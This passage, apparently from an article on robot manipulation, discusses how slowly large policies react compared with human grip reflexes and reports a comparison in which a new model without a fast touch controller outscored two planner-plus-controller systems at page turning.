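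Speed is another limit. The large policies in these experiments take about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to produce a new series of movements, while a person's grip tightens 0.07 seconds after a slip. One remedy is to pair a slow planner with a fast controller, as Helix does, and give the controller touch. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared two existing systems of this kind with the new model, which had no separate fast controller. On the same demonstrations, the two systems scored 14 and 29 percent, and the new model scored 70 percent. A quick reaction to touch was therefore not enough to make a robot good at turning a page, although it may still stop a wet cup from falling.
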